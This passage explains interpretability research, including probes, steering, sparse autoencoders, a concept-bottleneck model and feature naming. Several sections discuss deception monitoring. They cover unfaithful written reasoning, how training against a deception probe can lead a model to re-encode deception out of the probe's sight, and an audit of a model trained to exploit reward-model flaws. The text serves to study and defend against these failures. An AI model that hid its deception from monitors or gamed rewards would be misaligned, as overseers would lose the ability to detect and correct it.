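The probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. Detection and steering can require different directions. In a hypothetical layer with two numbers, a concept adds 1 to the first, while the length of the text adds the same varying amount *n* to both. Texts with the concept have the activation (1 + *n*, *n*), and texts without it have (*n*, *n*). The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel *n*, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes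 only the first number, so its direction is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which may disturb whatever else depends on it. If the texts with and without the concept have similar lengths, the difference between their average activations is (1, 0).

AxBench did not test whether this explains the probe's poor result, but the difference between averages did steer better than the probe. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples raised their AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor reason to expect a direction to control the model's behaviour.

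### A partial reversal for sparse autoencoders

The two studies damaged the reputation of sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues, who argue that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts, report that a Google DeepMind team deprioritized autoencoder research in response to such findings. But AxBench took its concepts from Neuronpedia, a website where language models had written the feature labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels partly explained the autoencoders' results.

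Jørgensen and Hansen therefore chose features differently, using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for the tag it predicted best. They kept only tags with enough posts, discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and selected the 50 best matches.

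On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA in AxBench. Randomly chosen features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as before. When Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the filter for effects on the output, performance fell only modestly, so features chosen just because they responded to a topic tended to make the model write about it. This is better evidence that the model uses the features than a match with a label would be.

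The comparison with LoRA is less reliable, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, not from the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on those concepts, probably because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have too. The test used the 50 best matches, so it shows only that some features steer well, and a particular concept may have no feature that controls it well. Prompting still had the highest overall score, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage", more useful for research than for products.

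### A language model with a concept layer

Instead of estimating concept vectors after training, developers can build a concept bottleneck into a language model, as in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which has 8 billion parameters. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes the design. Just before the model scores the possible tokens, a concept layer splits the activation into three parts:

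*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The first part, *k*, is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 named concepts. The second, *u*, is a weighted sum of vectors for about 100,000 concepts that the model develops in training, without predefined names. The residual, *ε*, is what remains. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so it also splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and one from the residual.

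Labelling more than a trillion tokens by hand would be impossible. Guide Labs had software collect tags from millions of documents, merge them into the 33,000 concepts and train an annotator to label short passages. Such a label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in the passage but not where. During training, the model combines its predictions for the individual tokens. If it gives three tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for "sports", the probability that the concept occurs at least once is

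1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.64

The finished model detects the named concepts with an AUC of 0.962. This figure measures agreement with the automatic annotator, so it would not reveal the annotator's mistakes.

Guide Labs says that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept layer, and the later technical report gives 87.6%. Both figures include unnamed concepts, so the share from named concepts alone can be much smaller. The calculation adds the absolute values of the contributions. If the named concepts contribute 2 to a token's score, the unnamed ones 5 and the residual −1, the concept layer's share is 7/8, or 87.5%. The named concepts account for only 25%, so a person who reads the list of them for that token would miss most of the explanation.

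The accuracy lost by adding the concept layer is hard to isolate. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, but those models also differ in data and design. In a fairer comparison, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data, and concluded that the loss does not grow with scale. It acknowledges that the fixed list of 33,000 concepts puts the smallest models at a disadvantage, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper.

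The report gives an example of leakage, a "sports" value that also contains information about gender, but none of its four measures of interpretability tests for leakage directly. To limit leakage, Guide Labs replaced the predicted concept values with the annotator's labels at the start of training, and later did so about half of the time. The rest of the time, training could still lead the model to put useful extra information into the values, as happened with the jointly trained knee models. One of the four measures checks whether the named and unnamed parts overlap, but "sports" could carry information about gender without that overlap. A direct test would compare how well the predicted "sports" value and the true label each predict gender.

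Unexpectedly, adding a concept's vector did not reliably steer a late version of the model from the first stage of training, even though every token score depended on the concept layer. The researchers attribute this to training without steering. The exact split guarantees that changing a concept's contribution changes the token scores, but not that the model will write sensible text about the concept.

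Removing a concept also had side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted the direction for "academic and commercial publishing", words such as "Publisher" became less likely, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because their vectors pointed partly the opposite way. Guide Labs fixed this by lowering the scores of only the words that matched the concept.

### When written reasoning is not enough

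Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this text for signs of deception or other bad behaviour. This is the easiest check available because it needs no probe or access to activations. But the text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Feldhus and Kopf conclude that explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

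A check that doesn't rely on what the model writes becomes more useful as written reasoning becomes less dependable. A probe might respond to signs of deception that never appear in the text. It could also raise false alarms or miss a form of deception absent from its training examples, and it is hard to measure how often either happens without agreed labels. Using a probe alongside a reader of the written reasoning can still help, because the two are likely to make different mistakes.

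### Training a model against its own probe

If a probe detects deception, it seems natural to train the model until the probe stops responding. Developers could add the probe's output *p* to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ*p*

The model can reduce *p* by becoming less deceptive, or by representing deception in a way the probe can't detect. Suppose a layer has two numbers, the probe reads only the first, and a deceptive answer produces the activation (3, 0). Training might change the activation to (0, 0) and make the answer honest. It might instead change the activation to (0, 3) and adjust the later layers to read the second number. The probe's output falls equally in both cases, but in the second the model is as deceptive as before. If deception improves performance on the task, as it may when a false claim of success earns a reward, the second solution has a lower loss.

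The developers then have a model that looks safer and a probe that no longer works. Training with a better probe may only cause the same problem in another form, since the loss still rewards any change the probe misses. For this reason, some researchers call training on the output of a monitoring tool "the most forbidden technique".

*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the Guide Labs model of the same name, argues that training a concept layer to match labels is an example of this technique. It warns that the model could appear interpretable although its concepts have no effect on its decisions. The objection is only partly right, and leakage is a more likely failure. The model's concept values affect the output because the token scores depend on them, and the training rewards agreement with labels instead of penalising an unwelcome concept.

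Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one probe, and the examples used to train it, out of the model's training. Afterwards they can train a fresh probe on the new activations. In the invented example, it would find deception in the second number. They also need to test the model's behaviour directly, in case the concept is now encoded in a form that no linear probe can find. Even a probe that never enters the loss can become unreliable if developers train many versions of a model and release the one with the lowest score, because the probe may just be failing to detect the concept in that version.

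## Finding unnamed concepts in language models and checking them

A probe can only detect a concept that someone has already chosen, such as deception. A language model may also rely on concepts that nobody has thought to test, so researchers need methods that find candidate concepts without being given them. Sparse autoencoders can do this for text, as they do for proteins and cells. The two studies that damaged their reputation, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, measured how well autoencoders could detect or steer with concepts chosen in advance, and did not test this use.

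### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that this difference explains why some results with autoencoders are poor and others are good. In detection and steering, the researcher supplies the concept, and direct methods such as logistic regression and prompting are hard to beat. In discovery, the researcher is looking for the concept. If she wants to know what makes people click on a headline, logistic regression on a model's activations may predict the clicks well, but it won't produce an answer in words.

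A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher could not have said in advance that it would answer her question, though she may recognise it at once. For example, she may be familiar with surprise but not have known that it predicts clicks. Schut and colleagues set a higher standard in chess, where they looked for ideas missing from human games.

The argument assumes that an autoencoder's dictionary is long enough to contain fine distinctions but short enough to search, and that people can check each candidate concept by other means. A feature for protests that misses a third of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still suggest the concept to a researcher, who can then label the headlines herself and count the clicks.

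The paper's position has softened since 2025, when its title advised against using autoencoders "to act on known concepts". The 2026 version drops those words and acknowledges increasingly good results with known concepts, including in steering.

Peng and colleagues arrived at their distinction by sorting published results, so those results naturally fit it. A simpler method that proposes equally good concepts would be evidence against it. So would an autoencoder that produces equally convincing concepts from a network that has learned nothing, or a different list of concepts each time it is trained.

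### From texts to hypotheses

Part of the positive evidence comes from an earlier paper by the same five researchers, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). Their method has three steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on lists of numbers that represent whole texts, such as headlines.
2. Select the features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks.
3. Have a language model name those features, and treat each name as a hypothesis.

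The features Peng and colleagues found in headlines included "Economic inequality" and "Direct requests or demands". In speeches to the US Congress, where the outcome was the speaker's party, one feature corresponded to criticism of Congress for failing to act. They report that their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the other methods they tested, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The other methods included prompting a language model for ideas, topic models, and selecting features without an autoencoder. This comparison addresses the first possible objection, although Peng and colleagues were testing a method they had invented.

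Anyone who uses the method has to test the hypotheses on new texts. If a dictionary had 1,000 features and none were related to clicks, about 50 would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. A hypothesis that passes on new texts may still describe a correlation rather than a cause. Peng and colleagues suggest searching medical records for symptoms that predict how patients fare, but a phrase in the notes might predict death only because doctors write it about patients who are already very ill.

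The same approach can compare two models. Peng and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Tjuatja and Neubig, who looked for kinds of text on which one model did better than another. They found that the larger of two OLMo 2 models gave higher probabilities to archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", a difference few people would have thought to test for.

### Tracing a rhyme and a sum

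The other main evidence concerns the steps inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a variant of the autoencoder called a transcoder, which reconstructs the output of one layer from the activation at an earlier one. Peng and colleagues recount a test in which a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and whose second line ended in "rabbit".

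A feature for words that rhyme with "it" and a feature for "rabbit" were both active as soon as the first line was complete. This suggests that the model had a rhyme ready before it began the second line, rather than finding one after writing most of that line. Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the model, and the results supported this explanation.

They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One active feature corresponded to a last digit of 5 and another to sums of roughly 40 and 50, and together they led to the answer, 95. Peng and colleagues have in mind concepts like "roughly 40 plus roughly 50", which a researcher choosing what to probe for in advance would be unlikely to pick.

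The interventions matter more than the names here, since the carrot alone might have activated the "rabbit" feature.

### How a language model names a feature

An autoencoder for a language model can have more than 100,000 features, too many for people to name by hand, so researchers use another language model to name them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers collect up to 15 texts that activate a feature most strongly, and GPT-4o-mini writes a short description of what they share. They then take 50 other texts that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini reads the description and predicts which texts activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5.

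A name can get a high score even if it is much too broad. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows the strongest examples for several features. In all three examples for one feature, the active word was "small", but the language model described the feature as adjectives of size and the nouns they go with. Suppose the feature responds only to "small", and a scorer using the name "adjectives describing size" is tested on 50 texts with "small" and 50 random texts. It correctly marks all 50 texts with "small" as matches. If two of the random texts contain "large" or "tiny", it wrongly marks those as matches too, and the score is 98 out of 100. If all 50 random texts were replaced with texts containing "large" or "tiny", the score would be 50 out of 100.

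The language model sometimes gives a feature the wrong name. Another feature responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but the model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

Matching a cell model's features against a gene database has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to having a language model describe features. Biologists wrote the database entries without reference to the cell model, and Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce an overlap at least as large as the one found. Many features match nothing, so the researcher knows that she hasn't identified them. A language model can describe concepts that no curator has listed, but it will produce a phrase for almost any feature. The model that writes the description and the model that scores it may also make the same mistake,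 especially when they are copies of one model. Neither method shows whether the network uses the feature.

### Names for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether good names are evidence of learning. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each model and on several altered versions of it:

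| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Randomised | Replaced all weights with random numbers of the same average and spread |
| Randomised except for words | The same, but kept the numbers that represent each token at the input and output |
| Before training | Used the weights from the moment before training began |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave every token new random numbers each time it appeared |

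For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model name and score them. In the main test, the model was given texts with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens activate the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the AUC curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control performed close to chance. The "small" and "Stark" features came from networks with random weights.

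Random layers scramble their input in the same way every time. The word "small" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, so its activation stays recognisable and an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. The control removes this consistency by giving "small" a different list each time it appears.

The features of the trained networks did differ, though the scores did not show it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

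*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is token *i*'s share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to "small", "large", "tiny" and "huge" has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers combine words into broader ideas. In random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not show this rise. Some features of the trained networks had both high entropy and accurate names, and these are the best candidates for learned concepts.

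Simon and Zou found a similar difference when they shuffled the weights of the protein model ESM-2. Database matching distinguished the trained network from the shuffled one because it tested for specific, complex concepts. An average naming score counts a feature for one word as much as a feature for an abstract idea.

Heap and colleagues argue that high average scores don't show that autoencoders find anything in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing. They also mention studies that found a clearer difference between trained and random models. Autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess networks than from random ones, and naming scores separated trained from random single-layer language models. In their own experiments, the gap was wider for the smallest models.

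The result weakens the argument by Peng and colleagues more for claims about what a model has learned, which need the comparison with a random network, than for hypotheses about headlines. A hypothesis about headlines is tested against clicks, so it doesn't matter whether the feature that suggested it came from learning.

### Different features from the same data

If a dictionary lists the concepts a model uses, training a second autoencoder on the same model should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same texts in the same order, varying only the random starting weights.

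Features have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the highest average similarity. Suppose the first run has features A and B, and the second has X and Y, with these cosine similarities:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing the two most similar features first, A with X, leaves B with Y and gives an average similarity of 0.50. The algorithm instead pairs A with Y and B with X, which gives an average of 0.825. Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm twice, once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner and a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

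Two autoencoders trained on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, each with a dictionary of about 33,000 features, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with a dictionary of 131,000, shared 30%. The researchers then trained seven more on the Pythia model, for a total of nine, and about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

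Many of these unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of longer words, and its description scored only 0.56. Features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but a researcher who trained only one autoencoder would miss many understandable concepts.

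The proportion of features that autoencoders shared depended on their design and training. It was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than the TopK kind, and earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller L1 dictionaries, had found that more than 90% of features recurred. A researcher can therefore get a more repeatable list of features by choosing a different method, but the list can still be wrong. In the invented protein example, an L1 penalty would favour the false signal-peptide feature every time.

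Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of its features. Dictionaries can still help people discover concepts, as long as they test each concept afterwards. But because the list changes with the starting weights, it can't show that a model lacks a particular feature. This is a problem for some safety researchers, who had hoped that listing every feature of a model might let them verify that it will never lie.

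### Nearly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction in the decoder stayed at its random starting value throughout training. In another, the random part was the encoder, which decides which texts activate a feature. A third, milder version let the decoder's directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. All were trained on the smaller Gemma 2 model:

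| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random | Decoder fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Average naming score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row comes from one autoencoder design and the other two rows from another. In the editing test, the researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a perfect edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

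Korznikov and colleagues say that their random baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but this holds only for the mildest version, which is partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this leaves a lot of room for learning. The versions with fully random parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, but still well enough that a researcher who saw only their scores might not suspect that parts were random.

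The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. This is discouraging for anyone looking for a rare and dangerous behavior in a model. It resembles the result for fish, where common body parts were easier to find than rare ones. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the failure isn't inherent in autoencoders.

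Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not autoencoders themselves. If a new design clearly beat the random versions, that would be better evidence that it had found something the model learned.

### A hidden objective as an answer key

Artificial directions provide known answers, but they are much simpler than anything a language model does. Researchers can also train a fault into a real model and see whether other people can find it, as the organisers of the image-classifier competition did. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a language model's goals in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

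Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Reward models have flaws, which a language model can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues invented a list of such flaws, including that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a model on documents describing them. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned a general aim, to do whatever reward models score highly, and not just a set of separate habits.

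Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only use the model as a customer would.

The audit shows that people can find a hidden objective when they have enough access. It is weaker evidence that autoencoders help, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Isolating the autoencoder's contribution would require giving some teams the weights but not the data, and others the data but not the weights.

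A planted objective is probably easier to find than a natural one. The training documents described the flaws, so a search could turn up text that explained the model's behaviour. A goal that emerges from rewards alone may leave no such text. It may also be vaguer, or affect behaviour only in rare situations. The teams also knew there was something to find, which an auditor of a new model doesn't. Giving teams a model with no planted objective would show how often they report one anyway.

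Nicolson's chest X-ray network had a more natural fault. He removed some patients from the training data, and the network learned the wrong association from the remaining data, with no text describing it. A similar test for language models could reward an undesirable behaviour without ever describing it. For safety, a failed audit may be more informative than a successful one, because tools that miss a planted objective are unlikely to find a subtler one.

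### Reading the neurons themselves

If dictionaries depend on their starting weights, researchers might do better to study the model's own neurons, which are the same for everyone. In an essay published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main meaning, whereas most work on autoencoders assumes that neurons mix too many meanings to be interpreted one by one. Neel Nanda, who worked on the 113-task study by Kantamneni and colleagues, objects that nobody can guarantee a complete picture.

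Both may be right. Suppose a neuron responds to legal language 95% of the time it is active, and to signs that the model is being tested the other 5%. A name based on its strongest examples would probably mention only legal language, which is its main meaning. That name is good enough for someone who wants to know what the model does with contracts, but an auditor who wants to rule out that the model behaves differently during tests needs to know about the other 5%.

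### New words for a model's concepts

Naming a feature "adjectives describing size" forces it into an existing phrase. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models divide the world into concepts differently, so some of a model's concepts will fit no existing phrase. They propose coining new words that both people and models can use. A good new word would be general enough to reuse in many situations but specific enough to have a precise meaning.

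The researchers add each new word to the model as a token with its own list of numbers. They put the token into instructions and adjust its numbers until the model's answers show the intended concept. The model's other weights stay the same, so the word has to draw on abilities the model already has. In their first experiments, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made repeated answers to the same question more varied.

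These experiments show that people can give a model a new word for something they want. But length and variety are human concepts that already have names, so the experiments don't test whether people can learn a concept that exists only in the model, which is harder. To test that, someone would have to learn the word's meaning from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves, and then use it correctly in new cases.

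A new word can also pick up meanings its inventors didn't intend. If the long answers used in training were also more formal, the new word for "long" might make the model's answers more formal too. This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck model, and a similar test would reveal it. Researchers could use the word in requests for casual writing and check whether the answers become more formal as well as longer.
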